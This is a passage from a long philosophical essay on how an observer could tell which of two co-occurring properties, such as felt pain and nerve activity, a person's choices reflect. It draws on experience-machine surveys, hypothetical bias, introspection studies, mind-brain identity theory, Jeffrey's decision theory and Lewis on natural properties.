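When De Brigard said nothing about what the real life would be like, so that *p* was roughly zero, the students split about evenly. They would all have left if they had cared only about reality, and all stayed if they had cared only about keeping the life they knew. When he added that the real life was nothing like their old one, 59% chose to stay. His groups were small, so chance could easily explain a difference of ten percentage points.

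De Brigard attributes the reluctance to leave to *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. The philosopher Basil Smith replied that people who leave the machine lose their relationships and their home, and that wanting to keep those isn't irrational. "The life I know" therefore also combines properties that coincide, such as being familiar and including one's relationships and home.

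In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) tried to separate the bundled properties with two online surveys in the United States. The first offered a permanent place in a machine that would simulate the person's friends and family. The second added that all those friends and relatives had already entered machines of their own. The share who thought they should accept rose from 42% to 68%, so relationships seem to account for many of the refusals. In a later talk, *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) concludes that reality matters less to us than people do.

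However, the second survey changed more than the person's relationships. If everyone you love has left, staying in reality will be lonely and therefore less pleasant. Their decision may also reassure you that the machine is safe, and you will no longer feel you are abandoning them. (Weijers told participants to ignore the effects on their families, but people don't always manage to.) Weijers also says that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable. The share of people who refused fell by almost half, from 58% to 32%, but this measures how many people changed their answer, not how much value any of them places on reality.

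### A stranger called Boris

To reduce status quo bias, Weijers also asked students to advise a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine and nearly all his worst in reality. Boris must now choose one of them permanently, and he won't remember choosing. Fifty-five percent of the students thought the machine would be best for him.

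According to Weijers, removing the status quo accounts for about 12 percentage points of the change from Nozick's version. But in the version with the half-and-half past, students also learned that the machine had already given Boris most of his happiest moments. Some of the 12 points may come from greater confidence that the machine works.

Rowland objects that Boris would be much happier in the machine, so people could value reality and still recommend the machine because they value pleasure more. He rewrote the case so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of 81 people, 73 then recommended the real life. Someone who cared only about pleasure should find the two lives equally good, but only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference. Of the eight who recommended the machine, seven either seemed to have ticked the wrong box or thought Boris would be safer or happier there.

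Rowland's and Weijers's results are consistent. When pleasure is equal, even a slight concern for reality is enough to decide the choice, so Rowland's result suggests that nearly everyone gives reality some weight. Weijers's result suggests that about half of people give it less weight than a lot of extra pleasure.

Both studies asked what would be best for Boris, a stranger, which is different from asking what participants would choose for themselves. According to Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, some people who reject the machine for themselves would tell a stranger to enter it. A bias that affects their own choice may not affect their advice. Or they may want something for themselves, such as staying with their children, that they don't consider part of what is good for a person.

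### Refusing to believe the scenario

People also reject parts of the story. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 34% of the students who refused Nozick's machine in Weijers's study gave reasons that contradicted the scenario, such as that the machine might malfunction. Löhr found errors of imagination among 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the non-philosophers who chose reality, so training in philosophy doesn't seem to help much.

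A small doubt about the machine can lead someone to refuse. Suppose someone cares only about her experiences, and values plugging in at 50 if the machine works and −300 if it breaks down and leaves her in agony. She will refuse if she thinks the chance of a breakdown is more than one in seven. De Brigard's *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) lists both risk aversion and status quo bias as rival explanations for refusals.

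Disbelief probably doesn't explain most of the refusals in Weijers's study. If we remove the roughly 22 students whose reasons contradicted the scenario, about 77% of the rest still refuse. But it is sometimes hard to tell a mistake about the scenario from a legitimate reason to refuse. Weijers also counted students who called the machine scary or unnatural as having overactive imaginations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this unfair, since the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's reasons for refusing.

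People's answers also depend on the device. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that 29% of people would accept an experience machine, but 53% would accept a pill. The pill makes people feel better without giving them false perceptions of the world, so unlike the machine, it doesn't separate pleasure from reality. People may prefer the pill because they object to being deceived, or only because pills are more familiar.

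Economists can study a modest version of the choice using real decisions. In one experiment listed in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register plans for experiments, participants decide whether a man called Alex gets some original notes or fake notes together with money. In some cases Alex will not know which he has. The experimenters plan to compare these decisions with people's answers to Nozick's question. If participants give up money so that Alex has the originals even when he can't tell, they must care about something besides his experience.

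Basil Smith doubts that any survey about the machine can succeed, because a person filling in a form isn't in the state of mind of someone who really faces the decision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a calmer person may judge better. This is a good reply if we want to know what is valuable, but a weaker one if we want to know what motivates people, because then what they would do under strong emotion also matters.

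### Paying to stop nerve activity that will not stop hurting

Suppose we asked our patient whether she would pay to stop the nerve activity in her burnt hand if the hand would hurt just as much afterwards. She would probably say no. If she would also choose that way, and her concerns are additive, then she doesn't mind the nerve activity in itself.

If she says yes, the observer should check what she imagined. Like the students who worried about malfunctions, she may not accept that the pain would remain, so she may be paying for a chance of relief. She may also take active nerves as a sign that the burn is getting worse. The observer can tell her that the burn will heal equally well either way, but she may doubt that too.

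The question may also make her think about her nerves more than she would at the clinic. In *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, Conlon (2025) set how much each attribute of an option was worth to participants in an experiment, so that he could check their choices against the true values. They reacted much more to some attributes than to others. When he told them the value of a desirable attribute, they gave it much more attention, even if they already knew the value. A patient who has just heard a careful description of nerve activity may therefore give it more weight than she would in a real choice.

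She has also never experienced pain without nerve activity, or nerve activity without pain. In the online experiment reported in *Preference discovery* (2025), participants had to learn by trial how much they valued fictitious goods. They eventually learned most of their preferences but not all, partly because trying new things was costly. Our patient can't try a case that separates pain from nerve activity even once before she answers.

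The observer can learn more by asking several questions. He can also ask what she would pay to stop the pain if the nerve activity were certain to continue. If she says £100 to this and nothing to stop the nerve activity alone, her answers add up to the £100 she pays for the ordinary anaesthetic. If she says £100 to both, she may mind only the combination, or may be naming whatever she usually pays for treatment. He can also reverse the question, as De Brigard did with the machine, and ask how much she would want to be paid to let a doctor restart the nerve activity without any pain. If she wants nothing for that, and would pay nothing to stop the nerve activity, a general reluctance to change things is unlikely to explain her answers.

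### How far do people pay what they say they would?

Researchers have often compared what people say they would pay with what they do pay, and they call the gap *hypothetical bias*. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2019), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 77 studies and found that people overstated what they would pay by 21% on average, and by more for expensive products. They also found that asking people directly for an amount gave more accurate figures than having them choose among products at various prices, although marketing researchers had commonly assumed the reverse.

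Other estimates are higher. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* analyses 462 observations from 87 studies that used surveys to put a value on goods, and finds that people overstated values by a factor of two. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga (2025), in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, cite an estimate of three. They also review studies that tried to reduce the bias by warning people about it before they answered. Of the twelve that published the wording of their warnings, only three clearly found that the warnings worked. Some evidence suggests that warnings help most when people don't know the product well, which would be true of our patient.

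If she exaggerates everything by the same proportion, the observer can correct for it. Suppose she says she would pay £150 for the ordinary anaesthetic and £30 for a treatment that stops only the nerve activity, and he knows she really pays at most £100 for the anaesthetic. He can then divide the £30 by 1.5, which gives £20 for the treatment. But if she exaggerates more about unfamiliar treatments, £20 is too much. And if she would really pay nothing for it, no proportional correction will turn her £30 into zero.

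All these estimates of hypothetical bias come from goods that people could buy, because researchers need real payments for comparison. Her answer about a treatment that nobody can provide has no such payment to compare it with, so the observer has to assume that people exaggerate about impossible treatments roughly as much as they do about apples and clean rivers.

### Do people know their own reasons?

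The observer could instead ask the patient why she buys the anaesthetic, and she would say that it stops the pain. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) gives a reason to be careful with such answers. They asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

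Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their choices and instead name a cause that seems plausible. In several of their experiments, outsiders who only heard a description of the situation guessed the same reasons that participants gave. The patient could have reached her answer the same way, since anyone who knows what burns are like would guess that she wants to avoid the pain.

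Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) question the conclusion drawn from the stockings experiment. People probably looked at the pairs from left to right. If no pair seemed better than the one before, they may have settled on the last one they examined. In that case they chose by order, not position, and were right to deny that position mattered. Because position and order coincided in the experiment, Nisbett and Wilson may have mistaken one motive for the other. They could have separated the two by having some people start from the right.

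The *choice blindness* experiments avoid this problem, because the experimenters know that the reported reason can't be right. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed fewer than a third of the swaps. Some gave reasons that applied only to the face they had turned down, such as liking the earrings when the woman they had chosen wore none.

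The same group later ran a tasting stall in a supermarket, where 180 shoppers compared jams and teas. Even when the two flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, shoppers noticed no more than half of the swaps.

Claire Petitmengin and her colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with faces, but for some choices an interviewer first helped people recall in detail how they had chosen. After these interviews, people noticed the swap 80% of the time. So people may be able to report how they chose if someone questions them skilfully and soon enough. The experiments also involved choices with little at stake, whereas a patient in pain is unlikely to forget whether she asked for the anaesthetic.

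Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know things about themselves that outsiders don't, including what they are feeling and attending to. Our patient's report that her hand hurts is therefore good evidence that it hurts. Her report that she pays *because* it hurts is weaker evidence. It is also one-sided, because she can feel the pain but not her nerves firing. She would be unlikely to mention nerve activity even if it did influence her, just as the shoppers didn't mention position.

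The same doubt applies to the students' explanations for refusing the experience machine. Weijers acknowledges that some may be invented, but notes that the explanations match reasons philosophers had predicted. This match is weak support if, as Nisbett and Wilson think, people arrive at such explanations by asking themselves what would be plausible.

### What could a brain scan add?

Suppose researchers find a brain signal that rises in proportion to the disutility of whatever the patient is trying to avoid. If *a* and *b* are again her disutilities of felt pain and nerve activity, P and N mark whether each is present, and *k* is a constant for the units of the scanner, then

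signal = k(aP + bN).

Whenever pain and nerve activity occur together, N equals P, so the signal is k(a + b)P. The scanner measures the total that the observer already knew from her purchases. He could scan her while she imagines a separating case, but her reaction to an imagined case may be as unreliable as her answer to a question.

Research on pain shows what varying properties separately can reveal. Tor Wager and colleagues reported in 2013 that a pattern of brain activity predicted how much pain people felt from heat on the skin. Hotter objects normally both send a stronger signal along the nerves and hurt more, so a pattern that tracks one will track the other. In 2015, Choong-Wan Woo, Wager and others varied the temperature and also asked people to imagine the heat as more or less harmful than it was. Both changed how much pain people reported, but the pattern responded only to the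 temperature. The imagining seemed to work through other parts of the brain. Varying only the temperature would not have shown that reported pain could change without a change in the pattern.

A scan can also show that someone is in pain without showing that she is acting to avoid it. The patient's scan would show pain whether she bought the anaesthetic to relieve that pain or to calm her anxiety.

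Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, is more hopeful about brain data. He argues that choices show what people are disposed to do, and that this is only loosely connected to how good or bad they judge their lives to be. If each type of judgement corresponded to the same type of brain state in everyone, a scanner could reveal the judgements directly. Sevilla wants to use this to compare different people's well-being, but an observer could also use it to study motives.

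He would first have to scan people whose attitudes he already knows, to learn which brain states go with which attitudes. For pain and the firing of nociceptors, he could study patients on morphine, which largely separates the two. He would then have to assume that our patient's brain works like theirs. For pain and the brain activity that always accompanies it, he has no such patients to study. A scan would show that the activity was present, which both accounts of her motives already predict.

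### Should economists use this evidence at all?

Some economists think none of this belongs in economics. In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (2008) argue that economic models contain no claims about the brain, so evidence about the brain cannot refute them. In their view, economists use the models to explain and predict choices, and should test them against choices. They accept psychology as a source of ideas for models, but not as evidence that those ideas are right.

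In their view, a clinic that sells only the ordinary anaesthetic does not need to know whether patients want to avoid pain or nerve activity, because either preference predicts the same sales. If the clinic later sells a drug that prevents one but not the other, economists can look at who buys it.

Dietrich and List disagree. They argue that if a preference is just a summary of someone's choices, it tells us little about why she made them. If you became a teacher and not a banker, saying that you preferred teaching doesn't explain much. A better explanation is that you see teaching as a contribution to society and care more about that than about money. In *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics*, a companion paper, they compare preferences to electrons, which physicists infer from any evidence that bears on them. But they don't want to replace preferences with brain processes, and they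 reject the view that economists should explain social behaviour in terms of neurons.

Dietrich and List have the better case on what our patient avoids. The clinic may have to decide whether to stock a drug that separates the two properties before anyone has bought it. Refusing to ask patients about it would mean ignoring evidence that is easy to collect, even if people exaggerate and misreport their reasons. Gul and Pesendorfer are right that a few real sales would soon outweigh patients' answers.

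Vredenburgh (2019), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, responds to two objections to explanations that use only choices. The first is that if preferring the anaesthetic just means choosing it, her preference seems to explain her choice by citing the choice itself. The second is that a good explanation should normally identify a cause, which a summary of choices does not do. Vredenburgh replies that both objections rest on a view of explanation that revealed-preference theorists should reject. They should adopt a *unificationist* view, on which a theory explains by bringing many different facts under a few general patterns. A preference can then help to explain a choice by showing how that choice fits with many others.

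This view gives an economist who uses only choices a reason to favour the account based on pain. "People pay to avoid pain" covers buying both local anaesthetics and morphine, while "People pay to stop their nociceptors firing" covers the anaesthetics but needs a further explanation for morphine. The advantage comes from choices in which one property occurs without the other. An account based on the brain activity that accompanies pain in every observed case would unify exactly the same choices as the account based on pain.

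## What if two properties coincide in every possible history?

Suppose one kind of brain activity accompanies felt pain in every possible history, so that even an imagined drug could not separate them. Philosophers disagree about whether it still makes sense to ask which one our patient avoids, partly because they disagree about what a property is.

### Properties as sets

On the simplest view, a property is just its extension, the class of things that have it. David Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, uses the word "property" for any class of things. The class of donkeys includes merely possible donkeys as well as actual ones, so properties that coincide only by accident are still distinct. Even if every actual animal with a heart also has kidneys, an animal with a heart and no kidneys is possible, so the two classes differ. But if two properties coincide in every possible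 history, their classes have the same members, so on this view they are the same property.

At the clinic, a patient with weights of 100 for pain and 0 for nerve activity had a different utility function from a patient with weights of 0 and 100. The two functions merely agreed on every option the observer had seen. If N now stands for the brain activity and equals P in every possible history, then

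−aP − bN = −(a + b)P

holds everywhere, and the two pairs of weights are two ways of writing the same function. Asking how the £100 divides between them is like asking whether a man who hates having an odd number of socks really hates odd numbers or numbers that leave a remainder when divided by two.

### Is pain a kind of brain activity?

In the 1950s, U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart argued that sensations are brain processes. Smart's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory*, gives Place's comparison with lightning. We recognise lightning by sight, but we learned by experiment that it is an electric discharge. "Lightning" and "electric discharge" differ in meaning but refer to the same event.

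In *Sensations and Brain Processes*, Smart (1959) rejected the view that brain processes merely accompany sensations. On that view, special laws of nature would have to connect sensations with arrangements of billions of neurons, and he could not believe in such laws. If pain is a brain process, no such law is needed, because "You cannot correlate something with itself." For example, a detective can connect footprints with a burglar, but not the burglar with himself.

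If Smart is right, a patient who avoids the pain also avoids the brain process, because they are the same process. It doesn't follow that the two *properties* are the same. The encyclopedia entry mentions a professor of anatomy who is also dean of the medical school. A student who hides from him hides from the dean, but perhaps only because the student owes the professor an essay. In that case, the student would still hide from the professor if somebody else became dean.

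Similarly, one brain process might have the property of hurting in addition to its physical properties. Smart, who credits this objection to Max Black, was less confident of his answer to it than of any other answer in the paper. He answered by describing sensations in words that leave open what they are made of. To report an orange after-image is to say, roughly, that something is going on like what goes on when one sees an orange in good light. David Chalmers later objected that this description leaves out the experience itself.

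Smart and Place also thought that the identity was contingent. Scientists had to discover it, and it could have turned out to be false. If they were right, pain occurs without the activity in some possible history, and we can sensibly ask which of the two the patient would avoid there.

Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, argued that no identity of this kind can be contingent. "The inventor of bifocals" picks out Benjamin Franklin, but someone else might have invented them. "Pain" and "C-fibre stimulation" are *rigid designators*, terms that pick out the same thing in every possible history where they pick out anything. If both terms name one thing, they name one thing in every possible history. (C-fibres are in fact nerve fibres outside the brain, and they can fire without pain. Kripke admits that he knows almost nothing about them, and his argument applies to any physical state that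 someone might identify with pain.)

Kripke then argues that pain and the physical state do not coincide in every possible history, so they can't be identical. It certainly seems that either could occur without the other. An identity theorist might reply that heat also seems separable from molecular motion, although it isn't. Kripke explains this illusion by saying that when people think they are imagining heat without molecular motion, they are imagining something else that causes the same sensation. That explanation fails for pain, because anything that feels exactly like pain is pain.

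Kripke also imagines God creating the world. Once God has set the molecules moving, heat exists, and he only has to create beings who can feel it. But after making creatures whose C-fibres fire, he would apparently still have to make the firing feel like pain instead of a tickle or nothing.

If Kripke is right, a history with pain but without the activity is possible, even if no clinic could ever produce it, and the observer can ask our patient about it. If the identity theorist is right, the patient may still answer confidently, but she will be imagining some other case, as people do when they think they are imagining heat without molecular motion.

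Kripke does not claim to have proved his conclusion, and critics have attacked both parts of his argument. Tyndal argues that we have no good reason to believe that any possible history contains pain without C-fibre firing, and that misleading intuitions make such a history seem possible. *Heat and Pain Identity Statements and the Imaginability Argument* appeals to unconscious pain. If pain can go unfelt, we pick it out by a property it could lack, just as we pick out heat. This second reply is less relevant to our patient, because she pays to avoid *felt* pain, which must feel like something. Tyndal's doubt is harder to answer, because Kripke's argument depends on what seems possible to us.

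Hilary Putnam's *The Nature of Mental States* argues against the identity theory in a different way. An octopus and a human can both be in pain, but their brains are very different. According to a passage quoted in *Putnam on identity theory*, the theory fails if even one psychological state they share has different physical correlates in the two animals. Putnam proposed that pain is a *functional state* of the whole organism, which roughly means that a state is pain because of its causes and effects, whatever it is made of.

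Putnam's argument gives the observer only limited help. An identity theorist can say that pain is one brain state in people and another in octopuses, and our patient will never have an octopus's brain. We could ask whether she would pay for an injured octopus to have an anaesthetic, but her answer would be about what she minds happening to others, not to herself. And if Putnam is right, pain coincides with a functional state in every possible history, so we would still have to ask whether she avoids the feeling or the functional state.

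Gozzano and Hill, in *New Perspectives on Type Identity*, separate this dispute from the weaker claim that each particular pain is identical with some particular neural event. Someone can accept the weaker claim and still agree with Putnam. Every pain our patient has would then be a brain event, but the property of being a pain would still differ from the property of being that kind of brain event.

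The observer could not learn from any of her choices whether pain is a kind of brain activity or merely always accompanies it. *The Nature of Mental States* mentions philosophers who claim that the two hypotheses make exactly the same predictions. So he may not even be able to tell from her choices whether he is asking about one property or two.

### One cheese, two labels

People who think that properties are more than their extensions can point to how shoppers behave. Dietrich and List count "80% fat-free" and "20% fat" as two properties, and in their theory the way a shop describes its goods can be part of the context. A shopper choosing between a cheese and some crackers at the same price might take the cheese when it is labelled "80% fat-free" but the crackers when the same cheese is labelled "20% fat".

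Dietrich and List can explain her choices by saying that each label makes a different property salient, and that she ranks a food she perceives as "80% fat-free" above the crackers and one she perceives as "20% fat" below them. This explanation requires a listed difference between the contexts, which here is the label. If every cheese always carried both labels, her choices could not reveal any difference between the two properties.

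The best-known experiment of this kind is by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who in 1981 asked people to choose between programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they described one programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble. When they described it as letting 400 people die, 22% did. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that many readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200", so they may not have read the two descriptions as equivalent.

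Someone who thinks properties are just sets can accept the shopper's behaviour and explain it differently. "Has a label with the words 'fat-free' on it" and "has a label with the words '20% fat' on it" have different extensions, and she may always care about both the fat and the wording. Dietrich and List themselves show that any explanation with changing concerns can be replaced by one with constant concerns, so such an account is available. Her choices show that the wording affects her, but not that the cheese has two properties where the set theorist counts one.

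The clinic could run the same test with two leaflets for one anaesthetic. In the first, it promises to stop the pain, and in the second, it promises to stop the brain activity that it says is identical to pain. If our patient would pay £100 after reading the first leaflet and £70 after reading the second, she may doubt the clinic's neuroscience. Smart pointed out that a peasant can talk about his aches without knowing anything about his brain. If the gap closes once a neuroscientist convinces her that the clinic is right, it came from her beliefs. If it remains, the wording matters to her, and the observer could still explain why in two ways.

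### Jeffrey's theory

Richard Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), attached both credences and utilities to propositions, such as the proposition that her hand will hurt. We can treat a proposition X as the set of histories in which it is true. If cr(h | X) is her credence in history h given X, and u(h) is the utility of h, the averaging rule that earlier gave the utility of nerve activity becomes

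utility of X = cr(h₁ | X)u(h₁) + cr(h₂ | X)u(h₂) + …

In Jeffrey's theory, if X and Y are true in exactly the same histories, every term in the formula for X's utility equals the corresponding term for Y, so X and Y have the same utility. A person therefore can't want one of two logically equivalent propositions more than the other.

Whether this applies to pain and brain activity depends on which histories we include. "Her hand hurts" and "that activity is occurring" are not logically equivalent, since neither follows from the other by logic alone. If we include every history that logic allows, the two propositions can have different utilities for a patient who minds only the pain, as long as she thinks the activity might occur without it. Once she is certain that the pain and the activity always occur together, the utilities are equal.

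At that point her credence in "pain without the activity" is zero. To find its utility, we would need her credence in each history given that proposition, which means dividing by zero. Jeffrey's theory therefore assigns no utility to the case that would show which of the two she minds.

We could attach utilities to descriptions instead of sets of histories. This would let us represent someone who would pay more for a raffle ticket numbered 1,001 than for one numbered 7 × 11 × 13 because she hasn't done the multiplication. But we would lose the guarantee that an option's value does not depend on how we list the possibilities. In Jeffrey's theory, the utility of her hand hurting is the average of its utility with rain and its utility without rain, weighted by her credences. If equivalent propositions can differ in utility, this average need not match the utility she gives to her hand hurting.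 Whether she accepts a treatment might then depend on how she thinks about it.

She could also lose money. Suppose a shopper values a cheese at £3 when she thinks of it as 80% fat-free and at £2 when she thinks of it as 20% fat. A trader who controls the label can sell it to her for £2.90, change the label, and buy it back for £2.10, leaving her with no cheese and 80p poorer. Real shoppers would notice sooner or later, but the example makes it hard to regard her preferences as reasonable. The finer descriptions may still be worth using to describe what people do, despite these problems. But Jeffrey's coarser theory seems to me the better standard for what a reasonable person should do, and we can explain departures from it by people not knowing that the descriptions are equivalent.

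### Bad because we dislike it, or disliked because it is bad?

In *Pain, Dislike, and Experience*, Guy Kahane discusses two properties that may necessarily coincide, being in pain and disliking what one feels. Philosophers usually test whether something is bad in itself by imagining it without its normal accompaniments. To test pain, they imagine feeling it without disliking it, as some lobotomy patients seem to do, and ask whether it would still be bad.

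Kahane describes a view, which he calls the *Necessary Dislike Theory*, that would make this test impossible. On this view, we necessarily dislike pain, and we dislike it because it is bad. No possible history would then contain pain without dislike. An opponent could agree about what happens in every possible history and still hold that pain is bad only because we dislike it.

The disagreement is about what makes pain bad. In *Subjectivists Should Say*, Jennifer Hawkins states the opponent's position as the claim that pain is bad "if and only if and because" the person feeling it dislikes it. "If and only if" specifies the histories in which pain is bad. "Because" adds that the dislike makes it bad, rather than merely accompanying its badness. Even a complete list of histories would not show whether this is true.

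We can still compare the two explanations by what else they imply. Kahane notes that if pain is bad only because we dislike it, it is a brute fact that we necessarily dislike this sensation and not, say, a green after-image. If pain is bad in itself, its badness could explain the dislike. He adds that if only our desires make pain bad, someone who doesn't happen to care about tomorrow's pain has no reason to avoid it, which most people would find hard to accept.

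Kahane himself thinks the sensation of pain can occur without being disliked. He holds that suffering, the state of having the sensation and disliking it, is what is bad, and that it is bad because of how it feels. He cites a patient with brain damage who reported a "clearly unpleasant" feeling somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder but could not describe it further. The patient seemed to feel the dislike without any definite sensation of pain.

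We could also use "because" to settle what our patient avoids, but only if her pain and the brain activity are two different things. If the activity gives rise to the pain, then she minds the activity because it hurts, rather than minding the pain because neurons are firing. This would be a good answer even if the two coincided in every possible history. But if pain simply *is* the activity, it can't give rise to itself, so we can't say that she minds one because of the other.

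The philosopher Elliott Sober suggested in 1982 that a machine could respond to one of two properties that necessarily coincide. A closed figure with straight sides has three sides exactly when it has three angles. Yet a machine could find triangles by counting sides or by counting angles, and an engineer could inspect its workings to see which. This is possible because a side and an angle are different things. If we erase one corner of a triangle, leaving a small gap, the figure has three sides and only two angles, and the two kinds of machine may classify it differently. But if pain is the brain activity, a scientist who examines how the patient makes decisions will find only one thing for that process to respond to.

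### What does the frog want?

The observer may be wrong to assume there is always a fact about which property the chooser prefers. In 1959, Jerome Lettvin and three colleagues reported that some cells in a frog's eye respond to small, dark, moving objects. In a pond, most such objects are flies or other edible insects, and the frog snaps at them. It will also snap at a pellet flicked past it. Does the frog want flies and mistake the pellet for one, or does it just want small, dark, moving things?

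The pellet is a separating case, and the frog's response to it shows what triggers the snap but not what the frog is after, because a hungry frog that wanted only flies but couldn't tell them from pellets would do the same. Ruth Millikan proposed that we look at what the behaviour did for the frog's ancestors. Snapping helped them survive because it got them food, so by this test the frog is after food, and snapping at the pellet is a mistake.

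Jerry Fodor objected that natural selection can't make this distinction. If all the small dark moving things around ancestral frogs were flies, frogs that went for flies and frogs that went for small dark moving things caught the same meals and left the same number of descendants. Millikan can answer that the ancestors would have starved if those things had been pellets. That answer relies on a possible history in which the small dark moving things weren't flies. She can't answer the same way about pain and the brain activity if they coincide in every possible history.

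Evolution is also a poor guide to our patient's motive even when it gives an answer. Pain probably evolved because it kept animals from injury, so by Millikan's standard her aversion might be to injury. But she pays for an anaesthetic that doesn't heal her burn, which suggests that she wants to avoid the pain itself.

I doubt that the frog wants flies *rather than* small dark moving things, or the reverse. It keeps snapping at pellets however many it swallows, so nothing it does seems to require the distinction. Our patient can learn what a drug does and change her mind, and she can say what she wants. This gives the observer more evidence, though two philosophers have argued that even speech leaves some such questions without an answer.

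### Interpreting what she says

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit parts". Every possible history that contains a rabbit also contains its undetached parts, so pointing can't distinguish the two meanings. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but he would have to translate "same" first. If he translates it as "belongs to the same rabbit as", the answers fit the second meaning as well as the first. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right.

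The observer could likewise take our patient's word "hurts" to mean that the brain activity is occurring, and reinterpret enough of her other words to keep everything she says consistent. On Quine's view, neither he nor anyone else would then have missed a fact about what she wants to stop.

John Searle replied in 1987 that Quine had considered only evidence available to an outsider. Searle knew that he himself meant rabbits and not rabbit parts, so he took Quine's conclusion to show that meaning involves more than outward behaviour. This reply doesn't settle the question for pain, although it is especially tempting there because our patient feels the pain and not the firing of her neurons as such. She can't tell from feeling a pain whether it is a brain process, just as she can't tell from seeing lightning that it is an electric discharge.

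Donald Davidson developed a less sceptical account, in which an interpreter works out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings together, and must find her largely reasonable and right about the world. This *principle of charity* favours interpreting our patient's desire as being about pain rather than the brain activity. She may never have heard of the brain activity, and could not recognise it on a scan. An observer who thought her desire was about neurons would have to attribute strange beliefs to her to explain why she never looks for information about them.

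Charity can mislead us because somebody may really have a strange wish. It also helps us choose the better description of her wish without showing that the two descriptions report different wishes. Davidson compared the remaining indeterminacy to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which use different numbers to record the same temperature. "She wants the pain to stop" and "she wants that activity to stop" might likewise record the same fact, even if only the first would help a nurse understand her.

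### Lewis and the more natural properties

Lewis thought the problem was worse than a choice between two sensible interpretations. Suppose two histories give someone the same evidence, and she behaves the same way in both. Her behaviour depends on her credence and utility for each history only through their combined contribution to her expected utility, so an interpreter can swap the two histories' credences and utilities and still fit her behaviour equally well.

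| History | Sensible interpretation | Perverse interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Things out of her sight are as they seem | credence 0.9, utility 10 | credence 0.1, utility −20 |
| Everything out of her sight is horrible | credence 0.1, utility −20 | credence 0.9, utility 10 |
| Contribution to expected utility | 7 | 7 |

Under the perverse interpretation, she is nearly sure that everything she can't see is horrible, and she wants it to be. Nothing she does in response to evidence counts against this interpretation, so Lewis concluded that an interpretation must do more than fit a person's behaviour.

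Lewis's solution was to favour interpretations that use more *natural* properties, those that make the things that have them genuinely alike. He needs this preference because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* explains, he recognises a property for every set of actual and possible objects, however miscellaneous. He would say that someone wants a long life, rather than that she wants a long life unless she was born on a Monday, in which case she wants one lasting an even number of weeks. She could have the stranger desire, but Lewis would attribute the more natural one unless something she said or thought showed otherwise.

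Lewis takes this to be part of what it is to have a desire, not a discovery about human psychology. The observer can therefore dismiss the hypothesis that our patient avoids "pain before 2050 and tickling afterwards", even though it fits every choice she has made so far.

Choosing between pain and brain activity is harder. Suppose for now that they coincide only in the histories she could bring about. Lewis says that everyone in pain shares the property of being in some state that plays a certain role, presumably a different state in different cases. That property is rather miscellaneous. A specific pattern of human brain activity may be more uniform, and so more natural. Lewis's proposal might then imply that our patient wants to avoid the pattern, which is hard to believe of someone who has never heard of it.

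In *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, Brian Weatherson argues that Lewis conflated two kinds of naturalness. One matters in metaphysics, for instance in stating the laws of nature, and the other concerns which conclusions a person can reasonably draw without special evidence. Colours are not very natural in the first sense, but anyone who has seen many green emeralds can reasonably expect the next one to be green. Weatherson thinks the second kind matters for interpreting people, because charity requires us to find them reasonable. A burnt person needs no special evidence to wish that the pain would stop, but she would need to know a good deal of neuroscience to form a wish about a pattern of neurons. On this reading, Lewis's proposal favours interpreting her wish as being about pain.

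Williams (2005), however, argues that the naturalness proposal has severe limitations, and *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (2015) finds implausible commitments in Lewis's use of it. Weatherson believes that his reading of Lewis avoids Williams's challenges.

Naturalness can't help us tell which property she avoids if pain and the brain activity coincide in every possible history. Lewis takes properties to be classes, so pain and the activity would be the same class, and neither could be more natural than the other. He would say that she avoids one property, for which we have two descriptions, and that we haven't failed to find out what she avoids.
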